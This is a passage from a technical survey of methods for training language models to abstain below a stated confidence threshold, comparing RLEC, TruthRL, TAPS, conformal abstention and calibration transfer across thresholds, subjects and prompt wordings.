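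He and colleagues also compared the 30B models at equal coverage, which removes the effect of where each one places its cutoff. The error rates among answered questions were similar, slightly lower for RLEC on pooled questions and slightly lower for RLCR in the benchmark average. RLEC's higher score therefore seems to come mostly from better-placed cutoffs, not from better separating right answers from wrong ones. If so, recalibrating RLCR's confidence scores using held-out questions might close much of the gap, but the researchers used the scores as the model wrote them.

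RLEC had two advantages that a correction would not remove. First, it could lower its coverage further than RLCR, which gave its highest confidence value to many answers, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. Second, RLEC responded to changes in t of 0.01, whereas RLCR wrote every confidence with a single decimal place, although its prompt allowed more. Changing t from 0.62 to 0.67 therefore can't change which of RLCR's answers the rule shows. This limitation comes from using written numbers, and external thresholding can avoid it by using a critic, whose output can take any value.

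The comparison used one training run per setting, which is too few to establish which method is better. The reversal between 4B and 30B is also a reason for caution. RLCR's training reward is twice the score averaged over all thresholds, so one would expect it to do well on that measure, but it did so only at 4B.

### Correcting a score on held-out questions

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how much a simple correction can achieve. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B for its best short answer to each question, then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. Let z be the difference between the model's internal scores for "True" and "False". The uncorrected confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the corrected one is

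1/(1 + e^(−(αz + β))).

They fitted α and β to the results on 500 held-out TriviaQA questions. A positive α stretches or compresses the scale and β shifts it, so the correction changes the confidence values but not their order.

They also trained a selector to judge answers. It is a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, each answer marked right or wrong. They then applied the same kind of correction to it. The table compares these filters with the models that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning to follow a threshold in the prompt. All figures combine t = 0.65 and t = 0.85. A correct answer earns 1 − t points and a mistake loses t, and the table gives points per hundred questions.

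| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: accuracy among answered questions | TriviaQA: points | Natural Questions: coverage | Natural Questions: accuracy among answered questions | Natural Questions: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, untrained | 79% | 57% | −14.1 | 57% | 26% | −27.9 |
| Trained, reward depends on t | 28% | 78% | 0.9 | 10% | 52% | −2.3 |
| Trained, fixed reward | 46% | 69% | −2.7 | 23% | 42% | −7.7 |
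| Filter, uncorrected | 71% | 64% | −7.5 | 51% | 30% | −22.9 |
| Filter, corrected | 20% | 77% | 2.4 | 11% | 36% | −3.1 |
| Selector, corrected | 31% | 86% | 4.2 | 10% | 57% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, correcting the filter with two numbers fitted to 500 marked answers turned a loss of 7.5 points into a gain of 2.4. The selector then improved the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.779 to 0.852. Most of the extra coverage came at t = 0.85, where the corrected filter showed only 2 answers to 2,000 questions, both correct, while the selector answered 21% of the questions and got 89% of those right. The gain in points was larger at t = 0.65, where it was 2.9 per hundred questions, compared with 0.8 at t = 0.85.

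The extra marked answers don't explain the selector's gain. When the researchers fitted the old true-or-false score to the same 8,000 answers, the filter stayed at 2.4 points. The selector beat the corrected filter in all three training runs.

Automatic marking could have distorted these results, because it accepted only answers that matched a reference after minor clean-up. One person reviewed 150 responses, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, and judged 40 of those marked wrong to be correct. The new labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but the review covered only a small part of the responses.

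On TriviaQA, the corrected filter and the selector both scored higher than the trained policies, while on Natural Questions only the selector did. The comparison isn't fair, because the policies learned from 504 questions and the selector from 2,000, and the policies used the b = 1 rewards that failed to make RLEC distinguish thresholds. Still, each policy took about two hours to train and each selector about 40 minutes, so a short policy run can easily take longer than training a selector and score lower.

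### What held-out questions can guarantee

The researchers fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions. At t = 0.65, only 37% of the filter's answers and 54% of the selector's were correct. α and β describe the relation between score and accuracy on one kind of question, and that relation can be quite different on another kind.

If future questions do resemble the held-out ones, a developer can obtain a formal guarantee. One method, conformal abstention, limits the overall error rate. Suppose the developer has n held-out questions and wants the system to give wrong answers to at most a share α of all questions (a different α from the one in the correction). The developer picks the lowest cutoff for which

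(wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, this is the lowest cutoff that lets through no more than 24 wrong answers. The added 1 covers the case where the system also answers the next question wrongly. If the next question is equally likely to be any one of the 501, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

That condition is called exchangeability. A new subject, a different group of users or an update to the model can break it. The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of held-out questions, so an unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too low.

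The guarantee also differs from what a user requests with a stated threshold. It limits the chance of showing a wrong answer, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes from the error rate among the answers shown. A system that answers 8 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets the 5% limit, even though most of its answers are wrong.

To check accuracy among answered questions, the developer can fix the cutoff, then test it on fresh questions. If the system shows 29 answers and all are correct, its accuracy at that cutoff is above 90% with 95% confidence, because a system with 90% accuracy would get 29 in a row right less than 5% of the time. The same test for 99% accuracy needs 299 correct answers in a row. Both figures assume that the test questions are independent draws from the questions the system will face. The test measures average accuracy, so some individual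 answers can still have a q well below t.

A developer could do all of this without a confidence score. They could test RLEC in the same way at each stated threshold and, if its answers fell short at 0.9, write 0.93 in the prompt instead.

### Better answers or better selection

A model trained to abstain may make fewer mistakes because it withholds answers that would have been wrong, or because training taught it to answer more questions correctly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by comparing methods at equal coverage.

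Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method withholds 50 answers, of which 32 were wrong. Eight mistakes remain among 50 answers, an error rate of 16%. If training also corrected three more of the remaining answers than it spoiled, five mistakes remain and the rate is 10%. In general, with coverage C,

error rate among answered questions = w/C − A − S(1 − C)/C.

Here w is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, and S is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. In the example, w = 0.4, C = 0.5, A = 0.06 and S = 0.64. Two methods with the same starting model and coverage can differ only in A and S.

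Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the fixed-penalty method with a threshold of one half. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, giving nine combinations. They compared each TruthRL model with the same starting model, using an outside cutoff chosen to give equal coverage. The average results were as follows.

| Method | Net corrections (A) | Withheld questions originally wrong (S) |
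|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Cutoff on the average probability of the answer's words | 0% | 59.5% |
| Cutoff on the model's true-or-false judgment | 0% | 74.8% |
| Cutoff on semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. The researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated a wide spread as low confidence. With this score, the untrained model chose which answers to withhold as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still made fewer errors (26.9% of answers against 31.3%), and by this accounting its whole advantage came from better answers.

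The split is exact, but S scores every withheld question by the starting model's answer. If TruthRL learned to answer a question during training but still abstained, S counts the abstention as a success. S therefore may not isolate how well the trained model's abstentions reflect its new abilities.

To improve the answers that the outside rule selects from, Zhang and colleagues trained each model with a plain right-or-wrong reward and then applied a cutoff, a combination they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, by 3.6 percentage points on average.

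Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's confidence signals, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. The most reliable remedy was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity at the end of a reply to predict whether the answer is correct. The researchers fitted a new probe after training to account for changes in the model.

With the probe, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. Its lead was larger over R-Tuning (8.1 points) and UCPO, another RL method for abstention (9.4 points). But the lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error rate was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average. These results suggest that training a model to abstain at a fixed threshold brought no consistent benefit over training it to answer and filtering the results.

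The study doesn't test whether either approach follows a threshold that a user names. The researchers set each cutoff to reach a chosen coverage, so only the order of the scores mattered. To apply a user's threshold of 75%, TAPS would also need scores that match its accuracy. All the rival models had fixed thresholds, so the results don't apply to RLEC. Nobody appears to have compared RLEC with an accuracy-trained model and a corrected probe.

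In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards for abstaining. At −1, an abstention earned the same as a mistake, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the implied threshold is only 5%, so coverage should have stayed high, but it dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0, changed coverage little. He and colleagues' analysis of GRPO predicts this pattern, because in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the gap between the two rewards cancels out. The poor control that Zhang and colleagues attribute to abstention training may therefore be partly due to GRPO.

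### When each approach is preferable

External thresholding is the better choice for a developer who controls the software around the model and has a set of graded questions similar to those users ask. The same reply can be used at every threshold, whereas a model trained with RLEC has to generate a new one each time t changes. The developer can also correct the score without retraining the model, save withheld answers for human review, and switch to a better score when one becomes available.

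The choice of score depends on the developer's access to the model and how much extra computation they can run. A probe adds almost no computation to a reply, but it needs access to the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy needs only the model's replies, but Zhang and colleagues' version takes ten extra samples per question. A written confidence takes little computation and is easy to get from any model, but its values may be as widely spaced as RLCR's.

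A threshold-conditioned model makes more sense when no such software runs between the model and the user, for example when people download a model and run it themselves. It also suits a developer who has no marked questions from the setting where the model will be used. On pooled questions, the 30B RLEC model nearly met its thresholds without any correction, but it fell well short on the hardest factual sets, as RLCR did.

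A developer can also train a model to abstain and then filter the answers it still gives. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination matched TAPS on TriviaQA and sometimes beat it on the other two datasets at low coverage. But the filter could only remove answers, so a user who wanted a lower threshold could not get answers to the questions TruthRL had declined. With RLEC, the user could ask again with a lower number in the prompt.

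## Whether the behaviour carries over to new thresholds, subjects and prompts

Users may state a threshold that never came up in training, ask about a subject the training questions didn't cover, or word the instruction differently from the training prompts. A model can handle one of these changes and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

### New thresholds

RLEC, which trains one model to follow the confidence threshold in the prompt, has been tested in the most detail. He and colleagues gave the model AIME problems at thresholds 0.01 apart, up to 0.95, and abstention rose steadily over the whole range. Training had used thresholds only up to 0.90, so the test seems to cover new thresholds both between and above the trained ones.

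The evidence hardly covers new thresholds. The training program rounded thresholds to two decimal places, which leaves only 91 possible values. Five passes through 30,000 questions make 150,000 prompts, and nine in ten of them had a randomly drawn threshold, so a value such as 0.62 came up about 1,500 times. When the model responded correctly to 0.62 on a new AIME problem, it had therefore already seen that threshold in training. To test whether the model can handle unseen thresholds, a developer would have to leave some out of training, such as all those between 0.6 and 0.7, or try a value with three decimal places, such as 0.625.

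*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested its models on two thresholds they had not seen in training, 0.65 and 0.85. But the models barely responded to the threshold, so the result can't show whether a model that does respond would handle unseen thresholds. I expect RLEC would, because its abstention changes smoothly from one threshold to the next, which suggests that it didn't memorise 91 separate rules. This is a guess, since He and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

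He and colleagues report that abstention and accuracy continued their earlier trends at the new thresholds, 0.91 to 0.95, with small fluctuations and no abrupt change. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it covers only five values just above the trained range. A model that treated every threshold above 0.90 as 0.90 wouldn't show an abrupt change either, and its constant results would be hard to distinguish from a gradual trend over so short a range.

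How far a tested threshold is from those used in training also depends on the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a small step in t, but it halves the share of wrong answers the user will accept, from 10% to 5%, and raises the matching penalty from 9 points to 19. A user who asks for 99% accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points, much further from anything in training than the penalty at 0.95.

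The 1,024 samples per problem measure the model's behaviour very precisely, but there are only 60 problems, and most are too hard for the model. The answers it gives at the 0.95 threshold probably come from a handful of easier problems. AIME also resembles the mathematics half of the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves when both the threshold and the subject are unfamiliar.

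### New subjects

Zhang, Diao and colleagues concluded from their R-Tuning experiments in 2023 that refusal is a general skill, which a model can apply to tasks outside its training. Their main measure, average precision, depends only on whether right answers rank above wrong ones, so a model could score well in a new subject and still put its cutoff in the wrong place. Refusal can also spread to questions where it isn't wanted. The model that Jain and colleagues trained to decline questions about recent events also declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions.

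RLEC, by He and colleagues, was trained only on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, then tested with the same prompt on several other kinds of question. These included the biology, chemistry, physics and health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam set, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Two other test sets, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, contained factual questions with no paragraphs to consult.

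The table gives the 30B model's average overconfidence (AOC) and its score over the ten thresholds. A model that got everything wrong would have an AOC of 0.45, and one that always abstained would score 0. The table leaves out GSM8K, where both models get about 95% right and so meet every threshold without needing to abstain.

| Questions | Similar questions in training? | RLEC's forced accuracy | AOC, ordinary RLVR | AOC, RLEC | Score, ordinary RLVR | Score, RLEC |
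|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 78.6% | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.329 | 0.353 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 27.3% | 0.221 | 0.000 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 66.6% | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro science | No | 76.7% | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.336 |
| GPQA | No | 47.1% | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | No | 20.0% | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | No | 8.3% | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

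RLEC improved the score on every set in the table, including the four unlike its training data. The MMLU-Pro result is the best evidence of transfer. The AOC of 0.002 there means that the shortfalls at all ten thresholds add up to about 2 percentage points, so the model must have got roughly 88% or more of its answers right at t = 0.9, compared with 77% when it has to answer everything.

On GPQA the model became more selective, but not selective enough. Its AOC implies that about 57% of its answers were correct at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, which average 75%. The 4B model did worse. Its AOC fell only from 0.175 to 0.157, and its score of −0.016 was still slightly below the score for abstaining on every question.

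The AIME results are evidence against difficulty as the explanation for the model's shortfalls on the harder sets. The model can solve only 27% of the AIME problems, yet it met every threshold there, while on AA-Omniscience, where it knows 20% of the answers, it fell far short. The obvious difference is that it had trained on mathematics. But in mathematics a model can also check its work as it goes, or notice that it has run out of room without reaching an answer, and it has no similar warning when it only half remembers a date. These results can't separate the effect of familiarity with the subject from the effect of the kind of question.

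### From one medical exam to another

Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty, tests a smaller shift, from one set of medical exam questions to another. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 25,600 medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA, then tested it on MedQA, which is drawn from the American medical licensing exam. Both sets are multiple-choice, and the prompt offered "I don't know" as an extra option. But a typical MedMCQA question asks for a fact in 11 words, while a typical MedQA question describes a patient in 114. The researchers checked for exact and near duplicates and found none.

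A question counts as "withheld" if the model abstained in at least half of its 16 replies. The last column gives the share of these questions that the model trained without a penalty got right.

| Error penalty λ | Implied threshold | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: accuracy among answered questions | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: accuracy among answered questions | Withheld MedQA questions the no-penalty model got right |
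|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% | 51.0% |

Accuracy rose with the penalty nearly as much on the new exam as on the old one, and it stayed above the implied threshold each time. The withheld questions also pass Wu and colleagues' second test, which requires that the model would have got less than a share t of them right. The no-penalty model's answers are only a stand-in for what each model would have answered. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 99% of questions in both exams.

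However, the cutoff moved. At a penalty of 1, coverage rose from 54% on MedMCQA to 76% on MedQA, although the no-penalty model is about equally accurate on the two exams. The longer questions apparently made the model answer more often. It still scored about 10 points per hundred questions on each exam, but answering everything would have scored 5 on MedQA and almost nothing on MedMCQA, so training added about half as many points on MedQA.

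Two of the three passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that answered every MedQA question would clear the 50% threshold. At a penalty of 5, the model answered only about 71 questions, so its margin of 2.4 points over the threshold could easily be luck. The strongest result is at a penalty of 2, where accuracy was 73% against a threshold of 67%.

### From mathematics to trivia

Wu and colleagues tested a much larger change of subject. They took the 4B models they had trained to report confidence on mathematics problems and tested them, without further training, on SimpleQA, the set of short questions about obscure facts. The models could answer very few of the questions correctly.

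The table compares the version trained with equal weight on every threshold, the version that uses the critic's prediction as its confidence, and three larger models that were only prompted to state their confidence. AUC again measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the points per hundred questions when software withholds every answer with confidence below 0.5.

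| Model | Forced accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Points at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | −79.6 |
| Written confidence, equal weights | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | −40.2 |
| Critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | −73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 9.2 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 16.7 |

Training on mathematics cut the calibration error on trivia from 0.821 to 0.459, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wu and colleagues call this a transferable "meta-skill" and say it proves that calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge.

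The calibration error can't support that conclusion. The model is wrong 94% of the time on this test, so almost any drop in confidence reduces the error. A program that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have a calibration error of about 0.44, slightly better than the trained model's, and one that always gave 0.06 would have an error close to zero. If nearly all the error is overconfidence, as seems likely, the model's average confidence fell from roughly 0.88 to 0.52. It may simply have learned from hard mathematics problems to report lower numbers.

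The AUC is better evidence, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. On trivia it rose from 0.561 to 0.704, where giving every answer the same confidence would score 0.5. On BeyondAIME, the hard mathematics set, it rose from 0.715 to 0.902. The gain on trivia was about three quarters of the gain on mathematics, though from a much lower start, so some of the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones carried over.

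This level of calibration wasn't enough for a threshold to work. At t = 0.5, the rule let through at least 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. At most 11% of the answers it showed can have been right, so a user who had asked for better than even odds would have been badly misled. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same calibration error but gained 9 points because it could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

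The critic had a higher calibration error than written confidence, which supports Wu and colleagues' statement that it carried over less well, but it ranked answers slightly better, with an AUC of 0.734. Its scores were much too high, though their order was useful. A developer with some marked trivia questions could fix this with the kind of two-number correction that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used, but without marked questions in the new subject, the developer would have no way of knowing that the scores were too high.

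A fairer test of whether calibration is independent of knowledge would use a subject where the model gets about half the questions right, and compare its reported confidence with a baseline that gives every question the same confidence. To beat that baseline, the model would have to report higher confidence on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

### New wording

All of RLEC's tests used the sentence it was trained on, with the threshold as a decimal ("at least 0.75 confident"). A user might instead write "75%", "three chances in four" or "a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer gains one", which all mean the same thing. It is unknown whether RLEC would treat these alike. Moon found that models without special training do not treat different wordings of a 75% threshold alike.

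The nearest evidence on trained models comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied plain refusal with no stated threshold. It used a variant of GRPO to train two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected score than refusing whenever q was above 10%. That threshold is very low, but some of the training problems had no answer, so refusing them was clearly right. The training worked, and in one version Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 74%.

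In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This is a more serious failure than failing on an unfamiliar prompt, because half of the training prompts looked just like the test prompts. The model learned to refuse when the prompt said it could, but didn't learn to do so on the half that lacked this instruction. One likely reason is the lack of exploration that Jha and colleagues found on MATH. If a model never refuses without an invitation, the algorithm has no refusals to reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before the user's message.

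A model's caution may depend on the exact sentence used to state the threshold in training. If so, a user who writes "don't answer unless you'd bet three to one on it" may get the same confident guesses as a user who asked for no caution, with no sign that the request failed. The refusal experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because a model trained on 91 different thresholds may interpret the instruction more flexibly than one trained on a single fixed sentence.

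Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers. In their human evaluation, Qwen3-4B had learned to refuse about 30% of the questions in FActScore, a set that asks for biographies, and MiMo about 20%. But they had also trained the models on long answers, rewarding replies in which a checker could verify every claim. Their accuracy measure counts a reply with no claims, such as a refusal, as correct. If the training reward did the same, it directly rewarded refusing questions that call for long answers, and the refusals need not have carried over from short questions.

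Prompts that call for caution without giving a number are harder to test. "Be very sure" and "this is for a patient's dosage" don't specify the threshold t, so no particular abstention rate is correct. A tester can still check whether a model abstains more when told to be very sure than when told to be fairly sure, and whether it drops its most doubtful answers first. Arora and colleagues' model did adjust to five such phrases, but it had been trained on those same five.

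Software that applies the threshold outside the model avoids part of the problem, because t never enters the prompt and a paraphrase can't change it. Somebody still has to turn "very sure" into a number. If the model is asked to write out its confidence, the wording of that request may also affect the result.

### What the model may be learning

If a model's confidence is reliable on familiar questions but only partly reliable on others, the model may have learned two different things. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this directly in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, to predict their chance of being right before they answered. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without written reasoning.

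This set-up makes the true chance q easy to measure. It is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The researchers also measured how consistent the model's answer was, whether or not it was correct:

consistency = 1 − H/log M.

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are all equal, which makes H largest, and 1 when the model always picks the same option. For example, a question might have four options, of which A is correct.

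| The model's probabilities | Chance of being right, q | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on A, the rest shared equally | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 50% on A, 50% on B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% on B, the rest shared equally | 0.03 | 0.69 |

In the first three rows, q and consistency fall together, so either would be a fair guide to when to answer. In the last row, consistency is the same as in the first, but the model is almost always wrong.

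Yax and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. They kept whole topics out of training, such as ophthalmology, and tested the models on those. Before training, the confidence that the models wrote out had almost no relation to q, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The gain isn't entirely due to training, because the trained models reported confidence through an added output layer and not in words.)

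The average doesn't show how much the results differed between subjects. For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with q. The model was as confident about many questions it nearly always got wrong as it was about questions it usually got right. It never predicted a chance of being correct below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true chance was often lower. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with q, so the model had learned to recognise its repeated mistakes in that subject.

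The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. It held out multiplication by a single digit, but training had included harder multiplication, as well as addition and subtraction at the same level. To check whether this closeness explained the result, the researchers tested every model on every set. Models trained on arithmetic followed q on arithmetic but followed consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic, so the result isn't explained simply by confidence being easier to estimate in arithmetic.

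The same pattern held for individual questions. When a test question was less similar to its nearest training questions, confidence matched consistency more closely and q less closely. The correlation with distance was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

Confidence came to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, it later followed q almost perfectly on the training questions, but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The models had in effect memorised which training questions they got wrong, so a developer who checked confidence on the training questions would greatly overestimate how reliable it is elsewhere.

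Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how settled its own answer is on any question, but has to learn from experience where its settled answers are wrong. That experience helps only with similar questions. A language model's training data contain falsehoods, and its answer may be as settled when it is false as when it is true.

Their training objective penalised every gap between confidence and q, including the gaps on repeated errors, so a badly chosen reward doesn't explain the result. The result is therefore relevant to the methods that train a confidence score with a similar squared error. It may also explain why the maths-trained model ranked trivia answers better than before but was still far too confident in them.

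It is less certain whether this applies to RLEC. RLEC's models reason at length before deciding, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake. The models in this study had to judge the question before answering it. Yax and colleagues list the lack of written reasoning and the models' small size among their study's limitations.

### Errors that a model repeats

If confidence in a new subject follows consistency, raising the threshold will remove errors on questions where the model's answers vary, but not errors it repeats every time. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions consistently and varies its answers to the rest. Of the 40 consistent answers, 30 are right and 10 are wrong. As t rises, the system withholds the inconsistent answers first, and accuracy among answered questions rises to 75% but no further. A user who sets t to 90% gets either the same 40 answers or none, because the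 model gives the 10 wrong answers as consistently as the 30 right ones.

The ceiling depends on the subject. In school science, most of a model's consistent answers are probably right, so it could meet a high threshold without being able to spot the mistakes it makes consistently. On obscure facts, more of its consistent answers may be wrong. This would fit RLEC's good result on MMLU-Pro and its poor ones on the factual sets, although He and colleagues didn't measure how consistent the wrong answers were.

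When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, the disagreement made the error easier to detect. If it had given 15 June each time, it would have appeared to know the date. Semantic entropy would miss a repeated error like this because it only measures disagreement among sampled answers.

Using marked questions from the new subject to correct the confidence scores helps only partly. It can lower the confidence of all 40 steady answers to about 0.75, which matches their accuracy, so a user who asks for 90% no longer gets these unreliable answers. But the user also loses the 30 that are correct. Separating them from the 10 errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document or an answer from a second model trained on different data, and these sources may contain the same falsehood if it is common enough.

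## Whether false answers fall, or only the number of answers

A model's overall error rate can fall because it abstains more often regardless of the question, because it abstains on the questions it would have got wrong, or because it answers more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues separated better choices about which questions to answer from better answers by comparing models that answered the same share of questions. Most papers report only totals, so readers have to work out how much each change contributed to the fall.

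All of this can happen within one experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues selected individual knights-and-knaves puzzles to compare models trained with penalties of λ = 0 and λ = 1. On one hard puzzle, the no-penalty model was wrong in 48% of its attempts and right in 41%. The λ = 1 model abstained in 70% and was wrong in only 8%, so its abstentions replaced mostly wrong answers. On another puzzle, wrong answers fell from 94% to 9% while right answers rose from at most 6% to 42%, so the penalized model had also become better at solving it. On a third, which the no-penalty model solved in 84% of its attempts, the λ = 1 model abstained in 53%, although it should have answered given its implied threshold of 50%.

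The models' own explanations don't show which abstentions were useful and which were wasteful. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions, and 59% contained explanations that cited time or effort, such as "This is taking too long." The explanations were similar whether the abstention avoided an error or withheld an answer that a less cautious model usually got right.

### Correct answers lost for each error avoided

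On the MATH competition problems, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. If the no-penalty model had abstained just as often, but at random, it would have got about 7.5% of all problems wrong. Random abstention would therefore explain 3.9 points of the 8.7-point fall. The other 4.8 points came from better choices about which problems to answer, or from solving them better.

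But correct answers fell too, from 88.5% to 62.9%, so the cautious model lost about three correct answers for each error it avoided. Suppose that switching to a more cautious model loses a correct answers and avoids b wrong ones. The score changes by λb − a, so the switch pays when λ is greater than a/b. In terms of the threshold, it pays when

t > a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the share of correct answers among those given up. If 75% of them were correct, giving them up makes sense only for a user whose threshold is above 75%. The table applies this rule to the rates Mohamadi and colleagues published for their separately trained models.

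| Change in training penalty | Correct answers lost, per 100 problems | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 problems | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Worth making when t is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 2 to 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 5 to 10 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0 to 10 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 75% |

The first step is a bargain. It removes almost half of the wrong answers and costs less than one correct answer per hundred problems, so almost any user who minds mistakes at all should prefer the λ = 1 model to the no-penalty one. The later steps are much more expensive. (The step from 1 to 2 is the least certain, because a difference of 0.2 points in wrong answers could easily be chance.)

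The last row is misleading if other models are available. The λ = 10 model beats the no-penalty model at any threshold above 75%, but it beats the λ = 1 model only above about 88%. By these figures, the λ = 1 model is the best of the five at every threshold between 14% and 85%. A hospital that wanted 80% confidence would therefore do better with the λ = 1 model, which was trained for a 50% threshold, than with the λ = 10 model, which was trained for 91%.

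Losing three correct answers per error doesn't mean that the λ = 10 model was too cautious for its own penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the no-penalty model did on the problems that each cautious model usually withheld:

| Training penalty | Implied threshold | Problems withheld, of 2,538 | Share the no-penalty model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% |
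| 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% |

The no-penalty model got 88.5% of all the problems right but a smaller share of those each model withheld, so the withheld problems were harder than average. Each share is also below the implied threshold, so abstaining on all the withheld problems was better than answering them all. Even at 75% accuracy, answering loses an average of 1.7 points per problem when a mistake loses 10.

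The increase in withheld problems from 321 to 878 also looks reasonable. If the λ = 10 model withheld everything that the λ = 5 model did, the no-penalty model got about 87% of the 557 additional problems right. That is just below 91%, so a user should want them withheld at a 91% threshold but answered at an 85% threshold.

He et al. found a similar pattern in a single model. When they raised the stated threshold on AIME problems, the number of wrong answers from RLEC fell much faster than the number of right ones, which hardly changed at low thresholds. Random abstention would also remove more wrong answers than right ones on a test where most answers are wrong, but it would not leave the number of right answers almost unchanged.

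### Mistakes that were not false answers

Part of the improvement on MATH came from better formatting rather than caution. Mohamadi and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if their program couldn't find a final answer in it. Such replies made up 1.6% of the no-penalty model's replies, but only 0.2% at λ = 1 and 0.04% at λ = 10. Learning to format answers properly is useful, but it doesn't reduce the number of misleading answers, since a reply with no readable answer doesn't mislead anyone.

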